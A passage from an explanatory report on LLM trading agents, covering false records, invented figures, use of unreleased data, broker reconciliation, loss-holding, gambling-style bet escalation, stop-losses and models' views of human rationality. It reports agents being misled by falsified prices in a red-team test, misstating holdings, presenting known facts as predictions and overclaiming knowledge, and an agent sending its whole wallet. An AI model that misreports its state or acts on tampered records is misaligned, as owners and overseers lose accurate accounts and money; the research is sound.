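In another test, false prices led the adaptive agent to buy nine Apple shares and five Microsoft shares and, a day later, to report selling them all, leaving a reported cash balance of $5,667.75. The next day it reported still holding the nine Apple shares and $3,352.95 in cash. Yan and colleagues treat this as the agent forgetting a sale, but it may instead have read a wrong record. The cash figure is within about $11 of what the account would have held if only the Microsoft shares had been sold, and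 a reconciliation mentioned in that day's log showed some shares remaining. The agent also made an ordinary error in carrying figures forward, putting its gain on Microsoft at $802.80 when its own purchase and sale prices imply $1,602.80.

### The same failures without an attacker

False records also arise by accident. The agent that Zhang describes received replies from its broker that looked like successes but contained no order number, and the harness recorded the orders as submitted. This happened with five trading rules that could each fire only once, so the agent used them up on trades that never existed. No automatic check detected the error, and the operator found it by reading the journal.

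On another occasion, all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The software didn't monitor drafts, so their stop-losses were never active, but every screen displayed the strategies as normal. The system also once showed the time of an order, 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, as the time of the trade, which happened at 9:34 the next morning. In each case the operator could be misled along with the agent, since both relied on the same software. These faults occurred within a few weeks of normal use, but they come from one person's system, so we can't tell from them how common such faults are.

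A similar failure cost real money in February 2026. An agent called Lobstar Wilde, which had its own cryptocurrency wallet and a social media account, tried to send a stranger about $300 worth of a token but sent its whole holding instead. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (OECD, 2026) values the holding at $441,000 and says the agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation.

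The agent's developer, who writes as pashpashpash, gives a more detailed explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session had crashed, and the developer had to start a new one. The files with the agent's personality and long-term notes survived, but the conversation did not, and it contained the only record that strangers had given the agent 5% of all the tokens in existence. The agent read its old transcripts and relearned its habit of buying tokens and giving them to people who asked for money, but it did not relearn what was in the wallet.

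It then bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance afterwards, and assumed that the 52 million tokens it saw were the ones it had just bought. At the developer's valuation of about $450,000 for the whole holding, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens, so the balance was about 1,500 times larger than the purchase. Checking the balance before buying as well as after, or dividing the $300 by the token price, would have revealed the mistake.

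### How often do models get the numbers wrong?

The most specific published figure is for an old model, GPT-4 Turbo. Ntale (2026), in *AI Trading*, tested five models on questions about company filings and reported that GPT-4 Turbo's rate of invented figures was about 11.4%. The others ranged from 8.3% for Claude 3 Opus to 22.7% for Llama 3 70B. These rates appear to be shares of the wrong answers only. If so, about 4% of all GPT-4 Turbo's answers contained an invented figure, since it got about 34% of the questions wrong. Ntale also labels the results as simulated or illustrative. They are of historical interest but are weak evidence about the models people would use today.

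A newer paper, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), compared agents' written reasons with the information they had been given. Its score rises when an agent cites outside events that the prompt did not mention, contradicts the price data, or states high confidence on weak evidence. One model scored high on 18 of 52 decisions (35%), and on 23 of 52 in a run without outside risk controls. Another scored high on 3 of 52. The samples are small and the score covers every kind of unsupported claim, so it doesn't update the earlier 11.4% figure. But the gap between the two models is wide enough to suggest that the choice of model matters.

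The type of error can also change as models improve. In *StockBench*, Chen and colleagues found that models built to reason step by step made fewer arithmetic errors than ordinary versions but more errors in the format of their answers. Format errors are usually safer because a program can reject an answer it can't read, but not a wrong number that looks reasonable.

Even a low error rate matters when an agent acts often. If an agent with 96 cycles a day misstates a figure in 1% of them, independently each time, it has a 62% chance of making at least one error on a given day. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 9%. Many of these errors would be harmless, but one that enters the agent's notes can affect every later cycle.

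### Figures that nobody has released

Economic statistics move markets on the day they come out, so a trader has to know which figures are available. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, could keep track of this. They asked it to answer as an analyst at 5 p.m. on each day for 60 weeks from January 2014, and to name the latest release of each of 13 economic indicators. They repeated every question ten times.

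On 20.2% of the days, most of the answers for at least one indicator cited a release that had not yet come out. No single indicator had such errors on more than 7% of days, but the total was higher because the errors for different indicators fell on different days. Many of the errors were understandable. For example, the US jobs report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on January 9, and the model seems to have dated it a week too early.

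The model more often made the opposite mistake, citing an old figure when a newer one was out. Crane and colleagues told it to assume a release had happened whenever it was at least 51% sure. This made its answers more accurate on construction spending but less accurate on consumer prices. Changing the instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

Newer models have related problems. *HindsightBench* (2026) gave models monthly economic data with the date shown, hidden or changed. According to Ren and colleagues, all six of the 2026 models it tested used knowledge of later events when they saw the date. The models' knowledge also ended three to six months before the vendor's stated cutoff.

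The harness can't rely on the model to report which facts it knows. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that couldn't be guessed by simple rules, but it reported knowing only 38% of all the facts. When it was told to answer as of a past date, its claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1% but its accuracy hardly changed, because it was still using what it knew and labelling the result a prediction.

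For an agent in a live market, claiming too much knowledge is more dangerous than claiming too little. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts after mid-2021, yet claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. An agent built on this model could guess an interest rate while claiming to know it. It is safer for the harness to supply every figure that matters, with its release date, and for the agent to use only those figures.

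### Checking the agent against the broker

Trading firms compare their own books with the broker's records every day, a process called reconciliation. An agent that trades every few minutes needs the same check before each order. The harness gets the current cash, positions and open orders from the broker and compares them with its own record and with any holdings the agent mentions in its answer. If they don't match, the harness holds the order back, corrects the record and prompts the agent to decide again.

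In a hypothetical NVIDIA case from Ren and colleagues, the broker could fill only 800 of the last 1,000 shares the agent ordered, so the agent's notes show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. If the agent later sold all 3,000, it would owe 200 shares without having decided to bet against the company. Reconciling the two records before the sale would reveal the difference.

Open orders are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent has ordered 100 shares and the order has not yet been filled. The broker correctly reports that the agent holds zero shares. If the harness checks only the shares held, the agent can order 100 more and end up with 200.

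How much this check helps depends on where the error comes from:

- **Invented numbers.** Reconciliation catches an invented balance or holding. It misses an invented sales figure or news event, because the broker has no record of either.
- **Stale or missing data.** It catches an outdated position and trades that never took place, such as those in Zhang's journal. It misses old news and economic figures that nobody has released.
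- **Errors in carrying figures forward.** It catches an error that changes the agent's count of its shares or cash. It misses an order for 200 shares that should have been for 20, as long as the account can afford it. The harness can prevent many such errors by doing the arithmetic itself. In *StockBench*, for example, the agent chose amounts in dollars and the harness converted them into shares.
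- **False records.** It catches a false copy of the account if the harness gets the true one by a separate route. If both come through the same faulty connection, the check will confirm the false record.

In TradeTrap the true log was intact, so comparing against it would have exposed the problem at the first repeated order. Lobstar Wilde is a harder case because the balance it read was correct, but the agent was wrong about where the tokens had come from. A balance check alone would not have stopped the transfer. The harness would also have had to compare the amount leaving the wallet with the amount just bought, or with the $300 the agent meant to give.

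Facts about companies and markets need different checks, such as a second news source. Xia and colleagues object that independent sources often don't exist for information that traders must act on quickly, and that fact-checking takes seconds while some trading decisions take milliseconds. The lack of sources is a serious problem, but the delay matters much less for agents that wait minutes between trades.

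Nobody seems to have measured how well reconciliation works for these agents, so the case for it rests on its logic and on firms' long experience with it. Ren and colleagues found no study that introduced faults into an agent's records and then reconciled those records with a broker's or a blockchain's. TradeTrap would be a convenient starting point for such a study because it already keeps a true log beside the false one.

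## Do they cut their losses?

A trader cuts a loss by closing a losing position before it gets worse. When the choice is theirs, language-model agents often hold losing positions instead, or bet again to win the money back. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with models from 2024 and 2025, and the models differ a great deal.

An account that loses a fraction L of its value needs a gain of L/(1 − L) to recover, because the gain has to come from a smaller sum. After a 10% loss it needs a gain of 11%, and after a 50% loss it needs 100%. By one set of figures, GPT-5 lost about 63% in Alpha Arena and would need a gain of about 170% to recover.

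With leverage, ordinary price moves can cause such losses. At tenfold leverage, a move of about 10% against the position wipes out the stake. A forced sale, which traders call liquidation, normally comes just before that point.

Leverage also rises as a position loses money, so an agent that does nothing holds a riskier position after every fall in price. If an agent with $1,000 of its own borrows $4,000 and invests it all, its leverage is five. After a 10% fall in the price, it has $500 of its own in a position worth $4,500, so its leverage is nine, and a further fall of about 11% would wipe out the rest of its money. The agent gets all its money back only if the price recovers before the position is liquidated.

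### Selling winners and keeping losers

The usual measure of the disposition effect is the proportion of gains realised minus the proportion of losses realised. Suppose an agent takes 30 of 100 opportunities to sell a stock for more than it paid, and 10 of 100 opportunities to sell at a loss. Its score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. An agent that ignored its purchase prices would score about zero. The measure uses proportions because a trader in a rising market has more winners to sell, so a simple count of sales would make an unbiased trader look biased.

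Taxes aside, the purchase price should not affect the decision to sell. The money is already spent, and only the asset's prospects matter now.

In April 2026, *Dissecting AI Trading* reported a disposition effect in agents built on 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In each market, either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models traded one type of share for 20 periods. Each agent began with four shares and 100 units of cash, and could not borrow or sell short. Cash earned 5% per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The share's fundamental value, its worth based on future payments, was therefore the average dividend of 0.7 divided by 0.05, or 14. The prompt included this value, and the market bought back all shares at that price at the end.

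An agent with only one kind of share can't choose between selling a winner and selling a loser, so the study tested whether agents were more likely to place more sell orders than buy orders when the last price was above their average purchase price. Such a paper gain raised that probability by 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Also controlling for the agents' own price forecasts reduced the effect to 1.6 to 3.3 points. The effect is small, but the sample of over 60,000 observations is large enough to detect it.

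Some of this effect may be sensible selling rather than bias. The study treated the four starting shares as if the agent had bought them for 14 each. An agent that had bought no more shares therefore showed a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is exactly when the share was overpriced and selling it made sense. Controlling for forecasts removes only part of this problem, because an agent may sell an overpriced share even if it expects the price to keep rising for a while.

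The agents also extrapolated, expecting recent price changes to continue. When the latest return was 10 percentage points higher, they forecast a return about 3.5 points higher over the next two periods and 4.4 points higher over the next ten, even though the fundamental value never changed. Their orders followed these forecasts closely, more so than human investors' orders usually follow their own forecasts.

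An agent that expects a falling price to keep falling should sell, so extrapolation can't explain why an agent would hold a losing investment. Whether an agent extrapolates or holds probably depends on the model and the size of the fall. In Wang's simulation of the 2020 crash, the agents sold most of their shares as prices fell, which looks more like extrapolation.

*Dissecting AI Trading* also tested instructions that discouraged particular habits. Without them, the average price was about 17, well above the value of 14. Telling agents not to extrapolate brought it down to 14.7. Telling them to resist the disposition effect brought it only to 16.5, a change that could easily be due to chance. But the price is a poor test of this second instruction. Agents that sell winners eagerly hold an inflated price down, so ending the habit wouldn't necessarily bring the price closer to 14. The experiment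 doesn't show whether the instruction made agents more willing to sell at a loss.

### Betting again after a loss

Models can also respond to a loss by taking more risk. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so it returned 90 cents per dollar on average, and the best decision was to stop immediately. Each game started with $100 and ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. Across 32 variations of the prompt, each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its bet, from $5 to $100.

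| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |

This comparison exaggerates the effect of choice, since a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to go broke. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test with three of the models. They fixed the bet at $10, $30, $50 or $70 in one group of games, and let the model bet any amount up to the same limit in the other. The models still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average, although they made smaller bets.

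In a further experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B went bankrupt far more often when it could change its bet each round. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was set at $70, in 5% when it chose one bet size at the start and had to keep to it, and in 85% when it could choose a new amount each round, up to $70. In the last case, its average bet was only $31, but it played for about 16 rounds instead of one or two. It always bet again after a first loss, whereas with the fixed $70 bets it usually stopped after its first loss or never bet at all. The small, repeated bets bankrupted it because each one lost money on average.

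After one loss, the models also increased the share of their remaining balance that they bet, by 58% on average. When the bet size was fixed, the share rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Both figures count decreases as zero, so they overstate the typical change.

In a related game with a choice of losing investments, asking models to set themselves a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models often raised their target during play, so it didn't work as a stopping point. A target can also keep a model playing when it is losing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to $66, wrote, "I want to reach at least $100 by the end of the game."

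Lee and colleagues had fairly good results from telling five of the models that the slot machine lost money on average and that stopping at once was the best decision. When the models could choose their own bets, up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction.

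It is harder to give a trading agent such an instruction, because nobody can tell it in advance that its next trade will lose money on average. But an agent that has no skill and pays fees is in much the same position as the slot-machine player, and it also does better the sooner it stops. The six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about current agents. The experiments are more useful as a warning about letting an agent choose a new position size after every loss, because the same freedom led LLaMA to bankruptcy.

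### Following instructions into a loss

An agent may also keep losing money because it is following its instructions. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market in which GPT-4o played several types of trader. A sentence or two in the prompt defined each type, such as a value investor, who buys what looks cheap, or a momentum trader, who follows price trends. A simulation typically had eight agents and ran for 15 to 20 rounds. Each agent started with 10,000 shares and a million units of cash, and a share had a fundamental value of $28.

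The agents kept to their assigned strategies "regardless of profit implications", even when market conditions changed and the strategies lost money. In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira wrote that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so".

In one market the price started at $56, twice the fundamental value of $28, and was still far above that value after 15 rounds. In another it started at $14 and rose towards $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents corrected a price that was too low better than one that was too high. The choice of agents probably contributed. Two of the eight were optimists, whose prompt told them that the higher of two possible dividends had an 80–90% chance, when the true chance was 50%. At those odds a share would be worth $40 to $44, so a quarter of the traders had instructions to overpay. The paper shows that agents follow such instructions,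 but it doesn't report how often they held a losing position that they should have sold.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a study by the laboratory that built the agents, has more data on its second group. Users created these agents in mid-2026 to trade cryptocurrency futures at live prices, mostly with pretend money. The users' settings largely determined how much risk the agents took. Each step up on a five-point risk setting added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage, and when a user named a level of leverage in the written strategy, the agent usually stayed close to it.

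Median leverage did not change with market volatility. The study sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had swung before the purchase. Median leverage was 5x in every group, although prices swung almost six times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

The laboratory tried to restrain the agents by having them work out how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents stated this distance in 45% of their decisions to open a position, but their positions stayed the same size as before. When they stated it, 5.8% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% when they didn't. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations. The study attributes the difference to agents tending to state it when they were about to trade aggressively.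 Still, the result casts doubt on any safeguard that relies on the model to notice a danger and act on it.

### Why would a program hold on to a loser?

*Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that models learn the disposition effect from human writing, which has many examples of investors holding losing investments in the hope that they will recover. This is plausible, but the training data also include textbooks that warn against the habit and descriptions of this kind of market experiment. If human text alone explained the effect, we would also expect all models to behave similarly, since they learn from similar text.

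Models don't all behave alike. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how people and models choose between gambles. Models trained to reason step by step chose almost as a rational decision-maker would, for losses as well as gains, while ordinary conversational models were less predictable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a laboratory market known for producing bubbles among people. Most models kept prices near the fundamental value and traded more rationally than human subjects. Neither experiment directly tests whether an agent will close a losing position, but they make it doubtful that human habits carry over to every model. They also suggest that the training a model receives after its initial training on text affects its behavior too.

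Models can imitate people's reluctance to cut their losses. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compared simulated traders with strong and weak loss aversion, which is a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. The strongly loss-averse traders were more likely to keep their trading style after losing money. All four models showed this pattern, though it was weaker in DeepSeek. A designer who gives an agent a human-like character may therefore also give it human-like mistakes.

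A second explanation is that the agent sticks to its plan. People who are responsible for a failing investment tend to put more into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), which looks for the same pattern in language models, lists several proposed causes in people, including money already spent and a feeling of personal responsibility for the original choice. A language model may escalate without either, because it reads its old plan before making the next decision and tends to continue a text consistently. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, an agent whose written plan leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period than one whose plan was neutral. If an agent has written that the price will recover, it rereads that reason to hold at every cycle.

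Lopez-Lira's remark about money suggests a third explanation, that the agent has no stake in the result. This could explain indifference to losses in general, but not a preference for keeping losing investments over winning ones. Human investors seem to avoid selling at a loss partly because it hurts to admit a mistake, which shouldn't deter a program with nothing at stake. Telling the agent to pursue money doesn't solve the problem either. The agents in *Dissecting AI Trading* had the problem despite instructions to maximise their final wealth. In the slot-machine experiments, telling models to maximise their reward tended to raise the bankruptcy rate.

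Loyalty to the plan and the instructions has the most direct support as an explanation, because changing the written strategy or the user's settings changed behaviour a lot. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also changed how much two small models bet by altering their internal activity while they played. They first calculated how this activity differed between rounds with unusually bold bets and rounds with cautious ones. The models bet more when this difference was added to their activity and less when it was removed. This suggests that bold betting depends on something inside the model as well as on the prompt, though the experiment doesn't show how that tendency arose.

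### When holding on is right

An agent can be right to keep a losing position. Suppose it correctly values a prediction-market contract at 30 cents, buys it for 20 and sees the price drop to 15 without any news. The expected profit from buying at the market price has risen from 10 cents to 15, and selling would lock in a 5-cent loss on a contract still worth 30. The market in *Dissecting AI Trading* is a clearer case, because anyone who held a share until the end received 14 for it. An agent that bought at 13 and saw the price fall to 11 was better off keeping the share than selling it.

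A useful test is whether the agent would buy the position at today's price if it didn't already own it. But this test relies on the agent's own valuation. A falling price may mean that other traders know something the agent doesn't, and an overconfident agent will conclude each time that the asset has become a bargain.

Holding a losing position is riskier with borrowed money. Someone who buys a contract outright for 20 cents can lose at most 20 cents, so waiting risks little. An agent with tenfold leverage can lose everything even if it is right about a coin's value, because its position may be liquidated before the price recovers.

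### The case for and against a stop-loss

A stop-loss takes the decision away from the model, provided that the harness or the broker enforces it. It doesn't create profit by itself. Suppose a coin costs $100 and its price is equally likely to rise or fall at each moment. If the agent will sell after a fall of s dollars or a rise of t dollars, the probability that it sells at the higher price is s/(s + t). With a stop at $90 and a target of $130, that is 10/40, or 25%. The agent gains $30 a quarter of the time and loses $10 otherwise, so it breaks even on average. Moving the stop up to $95 makes each loss smaller but lowers the chance of reaching the target to 14%, and the average result is still zero.

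Whether a stop-loss rule makes or loses money before trading costs depends on how prices behave. If falls tend to continue, the rule gets the agent out early. If prices tend to bounce back, it makes the agent sell near the bottom and then either buy again at a higher price or miss the recovery. Trading costs reduce the return in both cases, and a tight stop adds to them by causing more trades. A stop set closer than the market's normal daily swings will also close many sound positions.

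The best argument for a stop-loss is that a few large losses can account for most of the total. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, liquidations made up only 3.2% of closed positions but 74% of total losses. Agents that followed price trends and traded at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. A rule that prevented the worst losses among the high-frequency trend followers would have helped more than better judgment by all the other agents.

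Agents also failed to take profits. Of the 6,400 positions, 43% reached a price at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss, and only 13% kept at least half of the gain. This differs from the disposition effect, in which investors sell winning positions too early and hold losing ones too long, because these agents tended to hold winning positions until the gain was gone. By the study's calculation, a fixed pair of exits, one above the purchase price and one below, would have improved the result by 0.39% per position, which is large compared with the median position's loss of 0.33%. The calculation used past trades at live prices and assumed no slippage, the difference between the expected price and the one a trader actually gets. In a fast-falling market, real stop-losses would have sold at worse prices.

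More favourable evidence comes from a company that sells trading agents. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 positions that four of the company's agents closed between February and August 2026. About 18% involved real orders and the rest were simulated at live prices. The model set a stop and a target for each position, and separate software carried out the exits. The agents' planned risk did not rise after losses, and 97.5% of the total losses stayed within the agents' stops. The company has an interest in this result, but it published the trade data so that others can check the result.

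The stops worked mainly because the model didn't have to carry them out. Such a stop is a hard limit, meaning that software outside the model enforces it and the model cannot override it. It is only as reliable as that software, and between August 13 and 25 a configuration setting switched off the automatic stops and targets.

Small losses did not make every agent profitable either. The busiest of the four gained 1.14% on its average winning trade and lost 0.92% on its average losing one. At those averages, it needed to win about 45% of its trades to break even (0.92/(1.14 + 0.92)). It won 42.5% of its 1,507 trades, so it lost a little on average. A stop-loss can keep an unskilled agent from losing everything at once, but the agent will still lose money slowly.

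An agent can also be too cautious. In a simulated market studied by Vidler and a co-author, all trading stopped when the language model was even slightly averse to trading. An agent that doesn't trade avoids bad trades, but its owner may be paying for a service that does nothing. Wang's agents did worse in 2020, when they sold as the market fell and missed much of the recovery. Instructions that make a model more loss-averse could therefore cause the selling at the bottom that critics of stop-losses warn about. Lower leverage avoids much of this trade-off. A position without borrowed money can survive a 20% fall without a forced sale, which leaves time to check whether the original reason for buying still holds.

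## Do they over-analyse people who are not rational?

Language models often overestimate how rationally people will act. The evidence for this is fairly strong in choices between simple gambles and weaker in games where players try to outguess each other. The claim that this tendency costs trading agents money is largely an inference, and some newer models change their approach when other traders act differently than predicted.

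A trader who plans to sell soon has to predict what other buyers will do as well as what a share is worth. Suppose a share's future payments are worth $10 today, but it trades at $15. Someone who buys it and keeps it for good will probably lose money, but someone who sells it next week will make a profit if other buyers have pushed the price to $18 by then. Those buyers may never have worked out what the share is worth.

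### Guessing what others will guess

Economists study this problem with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random will average about 50, so someone who expects this picks 33. Someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning gives 15, 10 and eventually 0. No player can do better by switching if everyone else picks 0, so everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium.

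But 0 is a good choice only if the other players reason that far. If people average 35, the target is about 23. A player who stops after two steps and picks 22 misses by about 1. One who stops after one step and picks 33 misses by about 10, and one who reasons all the way to 0 misses by about 23.

The game is called a beauty contest, after an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In the example, as described in HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, newspaper readers pick the six most attractive faces from 100 photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the most popular choices. Keynes used it to explain why investors may buy what they expect others to value, regardless of their own opinion of it.

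### How models play the game

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game that other researchers had run with people. Each prompt contained the rules and a description of the opponents, such as students or conference audiences. Every model answered each version 50 times without feedback. The table gives the average guesses in three versions with 18 players. The winning number is two-thirds of the human average.

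| | Students of various faculties | First-year students | Game theory conference audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning number | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

The models usually guessed lower than people, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But a player has to guess below the average to win, so a low guess isn't necessarily a mistake. Against students of various faculties, the two GPT models guessed within three points of the winning number. Against first-year students, four of the five models guessed too high. Across four versions of the game, including these two and one where the target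 was half the average, 11 of the 20 model averages were below the winning number and nine were above.

HSE University therefore overstates the findings when it announces that the models often play "too smart" and lose. The models did not play against live people, so they neither won nor lost. The description does fit Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers were 22 points too low against students of various faculties and 12 points too low against game theorists.

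The prompt also makes low guesses hard to interpret. It described the model as belonging to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, intelligence and education. A model that follows this description literally should guess like a typical student, while a model playing to win should guess lower. A guess of 22 is therefore an excellent move even though it poorly matches what a typical student would guess.

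All five models adjusted to their opponents, and they did so in the expected direction in all six comparisons the study checked. The largest changes came from describing the opponents' scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against high scorers and 24.9 against low scorers. Claude's averages were 8.5 and 27.9.

The models were worse at judging how much to adjust. The winning number was 6.9 points lower for the conference audience than for first-year students. Claude and GPT-4o came close, lowering their guesses by 5.2 and 5.6 points, but GPT-4o mini lowered its guess by only 2.2, and Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by more than 15. All five also guessed higher against first-year students than against students from various faculties, although the real first-year students had guessed lower. The models may have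 taken "first-year" as a sign of inexperience.

Rewording the prompt could change a model's guess as much as changing its opponents did. When the researchers rewrote the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's guess against students of various faculties rose from 22.2 to 33.5. A trading agent built on such a model might predict other traders' behaviour differently because a headline used a different word.

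The models also missed a case where more analysis would have helped. With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so a player who picks 0 can't lose. None of the models' answers gave this explanation, and the models' average guesses against a first-year student ranged from 19 to 26.

People seem to overestimate models too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played three-player games for money. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and those who chose 0 against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability. But both models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had picked 50. The students' mistake cost them nothing, because any number below 50 would have beaten two opponents at 50. Whether misjudging other players loses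 money depends on the rules and, in a market, on the size and type of the position.

### Predicting what people will choose

Better evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes from a simpler task with no opponents. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, and compared the predictions with people's real choices in 9,831 problems.

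The study's standard of rationality is expected value, the average payoff of a gamble repeated many times. Given a choice between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $12, a person who maximises expected value takes the gamble, because its expected value is $6. Many people would prefer the certain $5.

The table shows how closely the models' predictions matched the choice with the higher expected value and how closely they matched people's real choices. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value.

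| Model | With expected value, direct answer | With expected value, step by step | With people's choices, direct answer | With people's choices, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

When the models answered directly, their predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When the models reasoned step by step, their predictions followed expected value much more closely than people's choices do. GPT-4o in effect calculated which gamble was better and predicted that people would choose it.

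Step-by-step reasoning also brought the predictions slightly closer to people's real choices, but it increased the average squared error for three of the four models, probably because the reasoning models gave all-or-nothing predictions. If 60% of people take a gamble, a prediction that everyone will take it is right about the majority but wrong about the other 40%. A trader can't ignore that 40%, because their orders also move the price.

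When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen. This suggests that the model can predict less rational choices when the prompt calls for them, but did not do so when asked about people, even though those predictions would have been more accurate.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the habit comes partly from training text. Editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so they may make people seem more rational than they are. People make a similar error when they interpret each other's choices. In a second task, the models inferred what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. A human trader may therefore share part of the problem. For example, a human or a model could see a large sale and conclude that the seller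 has bad news about the company, when the seller only needs cash.

These results are limited evidence about trading. The models date from 2024, and people who prefer a certain $5 to a risky $12 may be cautious rather than irrational. The study also measured predictions about individuals who could not affect one another, whereas buyers in a bubble react to each other's purchases.

### Right about the value and still ruined

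Some models also trade more rationally than people. The laboratory market mentioned in the previous section usually produces bubbles among people but mostly did not among models. In *LLM Trading*, which reports that experiment, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had 20 copies of one model trade a share with a constant fundamental value of 14 for 30 periods. They ran three markets for each of six models and 19 markets with people (students, staff and online participants).

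In the human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units (the square root of a mean squared error of 429.8) from the share's value of 14. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it was typically less than one unit away. Other models did less well. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, prices in the GPT-3.5 markets kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the share well below its value before correcting.

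An agent that bets on a price returning to its fundamental value can lose everything in a bubble created by human traders. Suppose a share is worth $10 and trades at $15. The agent borrows 100 shares, sells them for $1,500, and puts up $1,500 of its own money as collateral. If the price falls to $10, it buys the shares back for $1,000 and makes $500. But if the price reaches $30 first, buying them back costs $3,000, which is everything in the account. The agent loses its $1,500 and gets nothing back when the price later falls to $10.

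A broker would usually close the position sooner. If it requires the account's net worth to stay above 30% of the cost of buying back the shares, the agent falls below that level at about $23, and the broker closes the position at a loss of about $810. A price that high would not be unusual in a laboratory bubble, since the typical error in the human markets corresponds to a price of about 2.5 times the fundamental value, or $25 for this share.

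A false belief about people could be expensive here. An agent that expects other traders to notice the overpricing soon has a reason to sell short heavily. An agent that expects the bubble to grow might sell only 20 shares short. With the same $1,500 of collateral, it wouldn't lose its whole stake until the price reached $90. It could also stay out of the market, or buy the share and try to sell before the crash.

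However, Henning and colleagues did not test whether their agents had this false belief, because the agents never traded against people. They traded mostly with copies of themselves, without knowing who the other traders were, and saw prices close to the fundamental value. Trading near that value was sensible under those conditions, but it doesn't show what the same agents would have done if the price had doubled.

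When all six models traded together, the more rational ones did not clearly make more or less money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had kept closest to the fundamental value in their own markets, finished third and fifth. Grok-2, which had produced a bubble in its own market, finished last. The best and worst average accounts were only about 3% apart, and one of the three mixed markets had a clear bubble.

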